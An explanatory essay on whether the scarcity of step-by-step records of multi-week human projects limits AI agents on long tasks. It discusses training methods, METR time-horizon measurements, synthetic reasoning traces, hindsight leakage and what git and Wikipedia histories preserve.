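# Scarcity of training data recording multi-week human projects

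## What a record of a long project would contain, and why its absence might matter

A project record is a chronological account of one piece of work from start to finish. It covers what the people involved saw, what they did and why, which attempts failed, and what they revised. Few such records are public, because people publish the finished program or paper and discard the rest or keep it private. AI companies train their models largely on what people publish, so a model may have been trained on millions of finished programs without any record of the three weeks a programmer spent writing one.

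Some people think this gap will slow the progress of AI agents on long tasks. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in steps, using tools and reading the results. Agents already write and repair software for hours at a stretch. The concern is about work that takes people weeks or months, where much of the skill lies in planning, noticing that a plan has failed, and changing course.

### How models learn

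In pre-training, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty. The model learns grammar, chemistry and the conventions of programming languages without being told to, because they all help it predict the text, but training does much less to teach it a skill that leaves no trace in the text.

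In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on chosen trajectories, and the model learns to reproduce them. A trajectory is the sequence of observations, reasoning and actions of a person or an agent on one task, such as an error message, a thought about its cause, an edit and the result of a test. Learning to act by copying recorded demonstrations is called imitation learning. A project record is in effect a trajectory several weeks long, and if anyone had many thousands of good ones, supervised fine-tuning would be an obvious way to use them.

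Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts inside an RL environment, a simulated or sandboxed workplace with tasks and a grader. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and training makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. This works well where a program can check the answer. It is harder with a three-week task, because each attempt takes a lot of time and computation and may produce only a single score at the end. Length also makes imitation harder, because a model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, a limit called its context window.

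### Three weeks on one feature

Suppose an engineer spends fifteen working days adding offline editing to an open-source note-taking program. This is a favourable case because the code is public. At most companies, outsiders would see only the finished product.

| Days | What happened | What outsiders can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The engineer reads the old code and weighs three designs: lock a note while one device edits it, keep whichever version arrives last, or merge the edits. Keeping the last version looks quickest, so the engineer picks that. | Nothing |
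| 3–6 | The engineer builds it. | Nothing, because the engineer later folds the intermediate saves into one |
| 7 | In a trial with two laptops a paragraph vanishes. The engineer blames the laptops' clocks, spends most of the day on them, and then sees that this design is bound to lose text. | Nothing |
| 8 | At a meeting, a colleague who answers users' emails reports that most complaints come from people on phones with a patchy signal. The team changes the goal to phones first, with little data traffic. | Nothing |
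| 9–13 | The engineer deletes most of the first version and rewrites the feature around merging. | The new code, without the old |
| 14 | A reviewer reads the pull request (a proposed set of code changes, submitted for review before it joins a project) and asks what happens if two people rename the same note. The engineer fixes that case. | The question, the answer and the fix |
| 15 | The team releases the feature. | A one-line release note |

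The first eight days leave no public trace, though they contain most of what a beginner would want to watch. At the end of day 7, the engineer had already spent four days of work, had a tempting excuse available, and had to choose between patching the design and dropping it. Pre-training on the finished file teaches a model what merging code looks like, but it doesn't train the model to predict that choice.

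Some of what happens on a project is hard to put in a table. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, one of the people who built Google Docs describes what an engineer carries from one subtask to the next: a slightly better grasp of the problem, perhaps a trick for testing, and small hints that may add up until the engineer rethinks the whole approach. If a separate worker does each subtask and then forgets it, that learning is lost. Training data made up of short trajectories, one for each entry in the table, would likewise lack the links between them. It would include the failure on day 7 but not its effect on day 9, which is mostly why the failure matters.

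### What kind of shortage this is

Training data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay about how far a lack of data could hold back very rapid AI progress. The essay credits this division to Herbie Bradley. With a shortage of quantity, developers need more of the kind of data they already have, such as Wikipedia articles. With a shortage of quality, the data cover the right skills but show them done badly. With a shortage of coverage, the data don't show the skill at all. In the essay's example of missing coverage, which is close to the case here, a developer has plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no step-by-step records of experts building them.

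The claim about project records is that training data doesn't cover the day-to-day work of a long project. Another ten million pull requests would add quantity, and keeping only the elegant ones would improve quality, but the data would still contain no record of what happened on day 7 of a project. Quantity and quality become concerns again once somebody starts to collect project records. A developer with two hundred of them will want to know whether that is enough and whether the engineers in them were any good.

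### The claim in four steps

As an argument about the future of agents, the claim runs like this:

1. Public data contain almost no project records.
2. Models learn the skill of running long projects mainly from such records.
3. Nothing else supplies that skill cheaply.
4. Growth in agents' time horizons will therefore slow.

An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

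The steps of the argument can fail separately. A lack of project records in public data would do no harm if models can work out how to run a project from finished work or from their own attempts. The argument also depends on the word "cheaply", since developers can pay engineers to record themselves, so the dispute is partly about price. The conclusion is also vague about timing, because horizons might grow smoothly through tasks of several weeks and stall at tasks of several months. They might also slow for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and that would not show that missing records matter.

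Forethought's essay calls data bottlenecks plausible in the automation of AI research, because code is abundant but data demonstrating good research taste are scarce, and because what models learn through RL still seems to transfer rather poorly to tasks unlike those they trained on. If that continues, developers may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's work, by recording screens or constructing many RL environments. Forethought expects this to delay automation but not to block it permanently, partly because AI systems that are good at AI research could find learning methods that need far fewer examples. A modest number of messy records would then be enough.

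Second Thoughts makes a point close to the second step, but about human experience. Three people built the first version of what became Google Docs in about four months, roughly one person-year, and could keep the entire system in their heads. The author later founded a company whose log-analysis system took about a hundred person-years, and doubts that the person who built the first system could have built the second. The necessary skills came from fumbling through large projects, and some habits that suited the small project would have hindered the larger one. This is one engineer's testimony about two projects. Applying it to records also requires assuming that a model must find the equivalent of that experience in its training data.

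A bolder version of the argument draws on evolution. On this view, humans inherit some instinct for pursuing distant goals, and everything they later learn about projects builds on it. Language models inherit no such instinct. Developers normally make up for a missing instinct with an enormous dataset, but nobody has one for long-term purposeful behaviour, so models rely on the little they learn about it from ordinary training. The evolutionary claim is speculative, and even if it is right, it shows only that models must get the skill from another source, which might be reinforcement learning.

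### Why long tasks are harder for models

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and their success seems to fall off faster than people's does. Training is probably part of the cause. Short tasks are easier to write and grade, and a fixed amount of computing power allows more attempts at them, so training has probably included many short tasks and few long ones. This fits the claim about project records, but it equally fits the weaker claim that models need long examples of some sort, which long RL tasks would supply without any human record.

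Project records would help an agent meet some of the demands it faces while doing a long task, but would hardly help with others.

Agents' measured failure rate falls as a task goes on, and their time horizons differ a good deal between fields. Both findings fit badly with the simplest explanation for failure on long tasks, which is that agents make fatal slips at a constant rate. At one fatal slip per thousand steps, an agent would have about an even chance of getting through 700 steps (0.999^700 ≈ 0.5). Learning from records of other people's projects would do little to prevent such slips.

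Another possible explanation is that the agent is working from unfamiliar text. Hours into a task, it is reading a very long text that it wrote itself, of a kind that was rare in its training. If that text contains mistakes, the agent may continue the pattern and make more. Records of human projects would not contain the agent's own errors, but they would show people noticing and fixing errors, which finished work seldom does.

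Long tasks often require procedural knowledge that a search engine won't find. Lack of such knowledge is a doubtful explanation for agents' difficulty with the software and machine-learning problems researchers usually test them on, since models know those fields well, but it is a more plausible one for jobs in general. Long tasks also require judgment. A ten-line function is either right or wrong, but a day's work involves design choices, and a month's work usually involves other people and code that somebody will have to maintain. A record of a long project would show such choices and their results.

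Lastly, long tasks require managing time and effort. An agent can write a short function in one go, but to get the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments, it has to divide up the hours and the computing power. Agents are often poor judges of how long things take, and they tend to persist with a failing approach. The engineer had that second problem on day 7, and project records seem to address it more directly than the other weaknesses. It is unclear how much each of these demands contributes, so the second step of the argument relies more on a plausible explanation than on measurement.

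Whether people need the same kind of practice is also in dispute. People who run research projects well have usually finished a few of similar length, and students who have only written three-paragraph essays tend to struggle with their first long paper. People may need long examples just as models do, but get by with a handful because they learn more from each one (they have higher sample efficiency). If so, a model needs many more long examples than a person does, and the lack of records looks serious.

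However, people often manage a project bigger than any they have done before by learning from it as they go. In week three the engineer knew things about merging notes that nobody on the team had known in week one. An agent can learn this way too, but it learns less. If this is the real difference, the remedy is better learning on the job, either within the agent's context window or through RL on tasks that a computer generates as needed. Neither method is good enough yet, but they wouldn't require anyone to record a project.

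### Time horizons at the end of 2026

The usual figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and introduced the measure in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff hire skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. They run each agent six times on every task and fit a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written

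P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. If β were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a ten-hour horizon at 80%.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

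Models' time horizons have grown fast. METR put GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's newest results appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

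This makes the fourth step testable. The note-taking feature took 120 hours, three times a 40-hour week. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, or just under six months at the present pace, so if the trend holds, agents would have even odds of completing three-week tasks by around May 2027. Anyone who thinks missing records already limit agents should expect them to reach that point later.

The measurements become less reliable at this length. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) released in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that its human times are again mostly estimates.

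The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A modest slowdown in the trend could therefore come from using human time to measure difficulty.

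A larger difficulty is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and compares agents with people who come to the work without prior context, like new hires. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. That resembles day 7 but includes nothing like day 8, when the goal changed because of what a colleague said in a meeting.

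Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take a person alone many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and both tasks had fixed goals and were very well specified. Still, it is hard to see how agents could have got that far if skill at long projects came mainly from records of such projects.

AI models do much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, though Faisal adds that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,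 Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks. He argues that time horizons on real work, at 80% success, are 33 and 41 times shorter than the METR trend implies. Faisal's summary of the same analysis puts them at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because they depend on a conversion from a general index of AI capability to METR's scale. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the conversion were off by a fair amount, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

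So the claim fits the evidence best when limited to projects whose goals shift and whose success is slow to confirm. But RL is hard to apply to exactly this kind of work, as Newsroom America notes, and that alone could produce the same weakness even if project records were plentiful. Telling the two explanations apart would require training an agent on project records from a field that has no automatic grader and seeing whether it gets better at running projects there.

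## What finished work and written accounts teach about running a project

A model can learn something about how people work from finished products alone, because understanding how people made a thing helps to predict it. The first lines of a program file usually list the libraries it uses. Programmers often add some of these lines late, but a model reads them first, so it has to anticipate the code below to predict them well. Similarly, a model can predict the answer to a problem by working it out. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of 890, the answer to an algebra problem that takes polynomial division and some reasoning about divisors. A model that can do the algebra will give 890 a high probability, but a small model that can't may just memorise it, which won't help with the next problem.

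The trouble is that many different processes can lead to the same product. Training on a finished file x rewards the model only for p(x), the probability it assigns to that file. This is a sum over every process z that might have produced it:

p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x | z)

Here p(z) is how likely a process is before anyone sees the product, and p(x | z) is how likely that process is to end in x. Now take two histories of the note-taking feature. In one, the engineer chooses merging on day 1. In the other, the engineer first loses a week to the wrong design. If both are equally likely to end in this exact file, Bayes' rule gives

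p(z₁ | x) / p(z₂ | x) = p(z₁) / p(z₂)

so seeing the file doesn't change the odds at all. Real files do contain a few traces, such as a comment warning against relying on device clocks, and those would shift the odds a little. But mostly, if a model has any idea how often engineers lose a week this way, it got the idea from somewhere else. The obvious place is text in which people describe their work.

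### How written accounts distort the work

Scientific papers are a large and careful body of such text. As the biologist Peter Medawar argued in *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), a BBC talk, they also give a false picture of how scientists think. He objected to the standard layout, not to the facts reported. The results section presents observations as though scientists had made them without expectations, and the discussion section then asks whether they mean anything. Nobody observes that way, he said. A scientist starts with a hypothesis, reached by guesswork or inspiration, that determines which experiments to run and which observations matter. He wanted the discussion to come first.

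The order matters for a language model, which learns to predict later text from earlier text. Papers of the kind Medawar described give it plenty of practice at drawing conclusions from results but little at choosing an experiment to test a hunch, which is closer to what running a project requires. Medawar admitted to exaggerating, was thinking mainly of the biological sciences, and offered no survey of papers. Many papers now state their hypothesis in the introduction, but even his remedy would restore only the hypothesis that survived, not the failed guesses.

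Whole projects are also missing from the written record. In *Why science needs to talk about failure*, Ball writes that breakthroughs often come out of experiments that go wrong, yet research culture rewards only success. Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, can badly mislead readers. As an invented example, suppose one in ten attempts at some kind of project succeeds, and teams write up 80% of their successes and 10% of their failures. Out of 100 attempts, readers would see eight successes and nine failures, and conclude that nearly half of such projects work. A model trained on those write-ups would learn the same inflated success rate, and an agent acting on it will probably persist with a failing approach for too long.

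People who do write about a failure already know how it ended. Psychologists have found that knowing an outcome makes people overestimate how easy it was to foresee, an effect called hindsight bias. A month after the release, the engineer might write that keeping the last version was obviously going to lose text. It wasn't obvious on day 1, when that design looked quickest, or for most of day 7, when it was reasonable to suspect the laptops' clocks. The account would include the mistake but leave out what made it tempting, which the next engineer in the same position needs to know.

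### Postmortems

After a serious outage, many software companies write a postmortem, a report on what broke, when people noticed, what they tried and what worked. The writers usually build the timeline from system logs and chat messages, so the timings don't depend on anyone's memory. A good postmortem might record that the team spent forty minutes restarting the wrong server because of a misleading dashboard. Postmortems are about as close to a project record as public writing gets. But an outage typically lasts hours rather than weeks, and the goal of restoring service stays the same throughout.

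Game developers write postmortems of entire projects, which can run for years. The traditional format lists what went right and what went wrong. A typical entry might say that the team lost five months by changing game engines halfway through, and dropped the multiplayer mode to make up the time. Postmortems therefore record the causes of failure, the main decisions and rough timings, all of which are useful for planning. But they give very little detail. A 4,000-word postmortem on two years' work by twenty people has 100 words for each person-year. Postmortems also underrepresent cancelled games, because a studio that cancels a game has less reason to write about it and may no longer exist.

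A model can learn from such accounts that late changes of engine are expensive, and roughly how often projects overrun. In the formula above, the accounts improve its estimate of p(z). But they leave out the series of small observations that might have led the team to realise in week ten that the engine had to be replaced. Anyone who wants to train a model on those observations has to find them in other records or make them up.

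### Writing the missing thoughts

Several research groups have tried to invent the unrecorded thinking behind finished text. The basic method is to show a model the text, have it write what the thinking might have been, and add that to the training data.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, did this with mathematical web pages. They split each page into chunks of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read each chunk along with the three before it and wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the chunk left unstated. The researchers then trained a small model on the pages with each of these thoughts inserted at random before or after its chunk.

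The model then solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Training repeatedly on the same pages without the thoughts gave 5.7%, and training on a much larger supply of fresh pages gave 11.2%. Some of the gain must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is far stronger at mathematics than the small model. A fairer baseline is training on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include reasoning steps, which gave 19.4%, so attaching thoughts to the text they explain added about six percentage points over that.

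Wang and colleagues used a simpler method on a larger scale. They had a model read up to 2,000 tokens of a document and write an expert's analysis of it, which they appended to the document. They then trained one model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of these extended documents and another on 100 billion tokens of plain documents. The model trained on extended documents scored 50.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The other scored 19.2%, although it was trained on about three times as many documents.

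They also tried a generator specially trained to work out the thinking that leads to a given answer, which seems closer to recovering the author's own reasoning. It did somewhat better than ordinary commentary on five of eight tests and worse on the other three, including both coding tests. This suggests that a good explanation helps whether or not it resembles how the author reached the answer. That is fine for mathematics, where the aim is to get the next answer right, but less encouraging for teaching a model to run projects, where it has to learn the process itself.

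Both methods also deal with short passages. Ruan and colleagues call their approach "myopic" and think it may not capture the planning behind research papers, novels or large programs.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to reconstruct how whole programs were written. They took about 300,000 public code repositories and had a model simulate writing each one. In the role of project lead, the model saw all the finished code and wrote a brief and an ordered list of files to create. Then, in the role of a subordinate, it made a plan for each file, read related files and wrote the code. The researchers replaced the generated code with the real file, so every trajectory ended in the program that people had built. They continued training Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on a data mixture that was 12% these trajectories. For comparison, they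 trained it on a mixture with raw code from the same repositories in place of the trajectories.

The gains were small. The score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, rose from 34.8 to 37.2. The score on a test of basic agent skills rose from 29.0 to 30.1 at best, and the score on one of its planning tasks fell from 16.1 to 13.4 or lower. The repositories averaged under 5,000 tokens, perhaps a few hundred lines of code, so most were probably not long projects.

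The main problem is that the simulated team never gets anything wrong, and a larger repository wouldn't fix that. The lead can see the finished program while planning, and the team writes every file in its final form on the first attempt. If the method were applied to the note-taking feature, the team would choose merging on day 1 and go straight to the release. Version histories, which the daVinci-Dev and daVinci-Agency projects turn into training data, at least preserve some intermediate states.

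### Working back from a known fix

Another approach is to have an agent do the work itself and use the finished product only to guide it. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) applies this to about 1,800 bugs in open-source Python projects. Each bug came with the original report, the code before the fix, a set of tests, and the developer's fix.

In the first stage, one model reads the fix and lists what a developer would have needed to find out or do before writing it, along with an action that would reveal each item. For example, an item might be that a neighbouring function reads its input differently, and the action would be to open that function. A second model deletes any item that only someone who had seen the fix would think to look for. The remaining items, typically 18 per bug, form a graph showing which must come before others.

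The second stage works forwards. A teacher agent that hasn't seen the fix starts on the bug. The system generates two possible continuations of ten steps each. In each of them, a curator model may rewrite a single step to point the agent towards an item on the graph that it is ready to discover, after which the agent carries on by itself. The system scores each step as

progress = (items newly established) / (items available at that point)

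and gives the step zero if it establishes an item whose prerequisites are still missing. Of the continuations that make enough progress, it picks the shortest, keeps the first half, and repeats the process from there. If the agent's final fix fails the tests, the researchers throw the trajectory away.

One of the bugs needed a one-line fix. Without steering, the teacher agent went to the wrong part of the program and spent about 100 steps on an elaborate change that broke an existing test. When the curator steered it to look at how a neighbouring function handled the same kind of input, it soon found the fix.

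The researchers then fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on these trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports.

| Training trajectories | Bugs fixed | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own successful attempts, the usual method | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| The same, after four rounds of attempts at every bug | 43.2% | $0.86 |
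| Steered trajectories, cut down to the number the usual method yields | 42.4% | $0.85 |
| All the steered trajectories | 50.4% | $0.78 |

The second row matters because steering takes a lot of computation. Four rounds of ordinary attempts used about 20% more computing time than steering and still scored seven points lower. Most of the improvement came from having more trajectories, and the extra ones were for bugs that the teacher tended to fail on alone. Finished work is useful here because a developer's fix can help produce training data for tasks that are still too hard for the agent generating the data.

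Much of the difficulty of these bugs seems to lie in finding the facts on the lists. When the researchers gave one teacher agent just those facts, without any plan or fix, its success rate on the training bugs rose from 29% to 65%. So for bugs of this size, a finished fix reveals a good deal about the investigation that must have preceded it. It's unclear how much a stronger model would gain from such training. The models trained in these experiments are all small by late-2026 standards, and a frontier model may already infer much of this without help.

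### Learning from someone who knew the answer

All these methods share the weakness that the process is written with knowledge of how it ends. Suppose a bug could be in any of three files, and nothing so far favours one. A writer who has seen the fix will always open the right file. A model trained on many such trajectories has no access to the fix, so it learns to pick a file more or less at random. It also learns to carry on as if the bug must be there, because in its training data the bug always was, and it gets no practice at discovering that it picked the wrong file.

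This problem is easy to introduce by accident. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) wanted to recover the plans behind good stories, essays and reports. Their system drafts a plan and then rewrites it piece by piece with the finished text in view, each time keeping the version that makes the finished text most probable (in the earlier notation, it searches for the z that maximizes p(x | z)). Training on the resulting 20,000 plans raised a small model's score on one creative-writing test, graded by an AI model, from 73.7 to 87.5. But a plan that gives away the text also makes the text more probable, so the search rewards leaks. The main guard was an instruction not to copy, and the experiments don't measure how much leaked anyway. Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of search to refine their simulated programmers' thoughts.

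Ruan and colleagues have a better-founded guard, in a version of their method where the small model writes its own thoughts. For each chunk x it samples four candidate thoughts and picks one at random, with chances proportional to the weight

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)

where p(z) is the probability of the thought given only the earlier text, and q(z | x) is its probability once the model has seen the chunk. A thought that simply repeats the chunk makes the chunk nearly certain, so p(x | z) is close to 1. But such a thought is about as hard to predict in advance as the chunk itself, so the top of the fraction is no larger than it would be with no thought at all. Dividing by q(z | x) then marks down thoughts that come easily only to someone who has read ahead. Test scores rose steadily as the number of candidates went from one to eight, so the selection does help. The experiment doesn't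 show whether it helps by reducing hindsight or in some other way.

*From Patches to Trajectories* directly tests the effect of hindsight in training data. Whenever the curator rewrites a step, a program checks that every file and function named in it has already come up in the agent's work. A model that hasn't seen the fix then judges whether the reasoning follows from what the agent has observed. When the researchers removed these checks, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, losing two thirds of its gain over the usual method. A smaller model lost 8.2 points and fell to 35.0%, slightly below the 36.0% it reached with the usual method. Hindsight can evidently do real damage, and fairly simple checks prevent a lot of it, though they can still fail because they depend on an AI model's judgment about each step.

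The checks also leave one form of hindsight in place. They establish that a step is justified, but when several steps may be equally justified, the curator prefers one that leads towards the fix. The rule of keeping the shortest continuation has the same effect, so the trajectories contain fewer wrong turns than an unaided investigation would. Given the scores, this seems to be a good trade-off for fixing bugs. But to learn what to do on day 7 of a project, an agent needs examples in which a sensible choice turned out badly and somebody had to notice.

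The method also needs a task whose goal stays fixed, with tests to confirm the result. The goal of the note-taking project changed on day 8, after a colleague mentioned the complaints from phone users. Working back from the finished code, the first model would list "phones come first" among the things the engineer had to know. Nothing in the original request or the old code would lead anyone to look for that, so the second model ought to delete it. The agent would then have no reason to build what the team built. If the item stayed, the agent would be designing for phones a week before anyone had mentioned them.

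## What version histories of code, wikis and papers record

Many people save their work as they go in systems that keep earlier versions. These histories have an advantage over accounts written afterwards, because someone who saved a version on day 4 of a project didn't know what would go wrong on day 7. Programmers, Wikipedia editors and researchers have made enormous numbers of these histories public. How much a model could learn from them about running a project depends on how often people save, what they write down when they do, and how much they later remove.

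### How git stores a project

Most programmers keep their code in git, a version control system that Linus Torvalds created in 2005 for work on Linux. A programmer who reaches a point worth saving makes a commit, which is a snapshot of the project's files along with the author's name, the date, a short message and a pointer to the commit before it. Git computes an identifier from all of these:

id = H(files, author, date, message, ids of the preceding commits)

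H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and gives a different string if any part of the input changes. Each identifier depends on the ones before it, so changing an old commit also changes the identifier of every commit built on it. Git lets people rewrite history, but anyone who kept the old identifiers can tell that it happened.

A programmer can try something out on a separate line of commits, called a branch, and merge it into the main branch later. Bird, Rigby and colleagues (2009), in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git*, stress that all this happens first on the programmer's own computer. Other people see a commit only after the programmer uploads it or lets somebody fetch it.

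On GitHub, the most popular host for git projects, contributions usually arrive as pull requests, each of which can hold several commits. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) explains that after the review, a core member of the project merges the pull request, rejects it or asks for changes. An ordinary merge keeps every commit, but a squash merge adds only a single combined commit to the main branch.

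If the engineer adding offline editing to the note-taking program had committed every evening and merged in the ordinary way, outsiders could read roughly a dozen successive versions of the feature. They would see the first design grow from day 3 to day 6 and mostly disappear on day 9, perhaps with a message explaining that the design lost text. Git can hold a fair outline of a three-week project if people use it this way.

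### Attempts that never reach a commit

Even programmers who commit every evening overwrite many changes during the day, and the version history doesn't record them. For *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*, Negara, Vakilian and colleagues used a code editor add-on to record every edit by 24 Java developers over 1,652 hours of work. They could compare the edits with the commits for 15 of the developers, and found that later edits had overwritten 37% of changes before the next commit. In their example, a programmer changes a number in a formula from 5 to 4.9 and then to 4.89, and the commit contains only 4.89. Some of the lost changes were trivial, such as disabling a line and restoring it, but 78% were real edits, or about 29% of all changes.

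The study dates from 2012, and programmers' habits may have changed since. The switch to git probably accounts for little of any change, since Bird and colleagues found that commits shrank by only about two lines when projects adopted it.

Git also doesn't record anything that leaves files unchanged, such as reading code, searching it or running tests. The developers in Negara's study ran tests 9,639 times, or about six times per recorded hour. At that rate, the 120 hours of work on the note-taking feature would include about 700 test runs. The engineer would have based many of the next edits on the test results, but the history would not include those results.

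### Rewritten and squashed history

Programmers often tidy their commits before sharing them, for example by reordering, dropping or combining them, because reviewers would rather read one clean change than many small fixes. Bird and colleagues call git history "revisionist" for this reason, and warn that an official repository may not show how the code reached its present state.

Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, describe how squashing reduces a feature that took three weeks, twenty commits and several reviewers to one change by one author on one date, with no record of the debugging. In eight well-known projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests had more than one commit, so squashing them would erase the separate steps. The practice is clearly spreading. Among public projects with over 1,000 commits,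 the share with at least one recognisable squash merge rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, though this doesn't measure how much of their work those projects squash.

The original commits often survive on the pull request's page, which is how Bock and colleagues could count them, so a patient collector can recover them. Recovery is harder if the contributor has rewritten the commits. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) describes a pull request in an Apache project that no longer leads to two commits reviewers had commented on.

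Two large studies of how often repository histories are rewritten reached very different figures. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, compared successive snapshots of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and found altered histories in 1.1% of them. Mockus (2026), in *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, used a log of public uploads to GitHub and found that an uploaded history had been replaced at some point in 25% of 78 million repositories. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods. An archive that takes occasional snapshots misses commits that appear and vanish between them, whereas the log has an entry for each upload. Mockus's figure seems the better guide to the loss of intermediate work.

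The amount of content that disappears is harder to estimate. At least 6.5% of the 1.1 billion commits in the log were rewritten away and are also missing from World of Code, a very large research archive. Another 40% are missing from the archive, but the data don't show why. Possible causes include deleted repositories and gaps in collection. The 6.5% figure overstates the loss in one respect, because a rewritten commit often comes back with the same change under a new identifier. But neither study can detect tidying that programmers do before their first upload, which happened on days 3 to 6 of the note-taking project and may well be the most common kind.

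Rewritten histories also seem more common in the projects that a collector of training data would want most. Rapaport and colleagues found them in about 3.3% of repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, but in only 0.3% of those with one star or none. Pull-request branches accounted for 38% of the alterations they observed.

Failed attempts can also disappear because a developer may delete a branch after reviewers reject it. Bird and colleagues call the commits that remain "success selected". GitHub preserves some failed attempts by keeping a page for each rejected pull request, but it has no such page for a design that an engineer abandons before asking for a review.

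The fullest record is usually on the developer's own machine, where git keeps private logs of each switch between branches and each rewrite of the commit history. Employers could collect these logs from their staff, but outsiders can't. Git doesn't record conversations. Review comments stay on the pull request, and news from the meeting on day 8 would be in the repository only if somebody typed it in.

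AI agents now make commits too, and Bock and colleagues point out that a commit written with an AI assistant can look identical to one a person wrote alone. Histories that predate these tools are therefore the safer source on how people run projects, but their number is fixed.

### Wikipedia edits and preprint versions

Wikipedia keeps a much stricter history. Each time an editor publishes a change, the site saves the whole page with the time, the editor's account and an optional summary. Editors can undo one another's work but can't remove it from the history, so a bad paragraph that lasted ten minutes in 2009 is normally still recorded. Administrators can hide particular revisions. When they delete an article, its history disappears from public view, so failed articles are underrepresented here as well.

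Each article also has a talk page, where editors argue about sources, structure and wording. Unlike most commit messages, talk pages record reasons, including reasons for rejecting a proposal. They omit what an editor read and decided not to use. A careful editor may also write a whole section offline and paste it in as one edit.

The larger limitation is that most Wikipedia articles grow over years through small changes by people who share no plan or deadline, so their histories don't record a project. The closest thing to a project is probably an attempt to have an article accepted as a "featured article", Wikipedia's highest grade. Reviewers post objections and the main editor answers them in public, sometimes for weeks. Meta's PEER, a 2022 writing model, learned from Wikipedia's edit history to plan, make and explain edits. Its training examples were single edits, so they would teach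 a model to improve a paragraph but not to organise a month's work.

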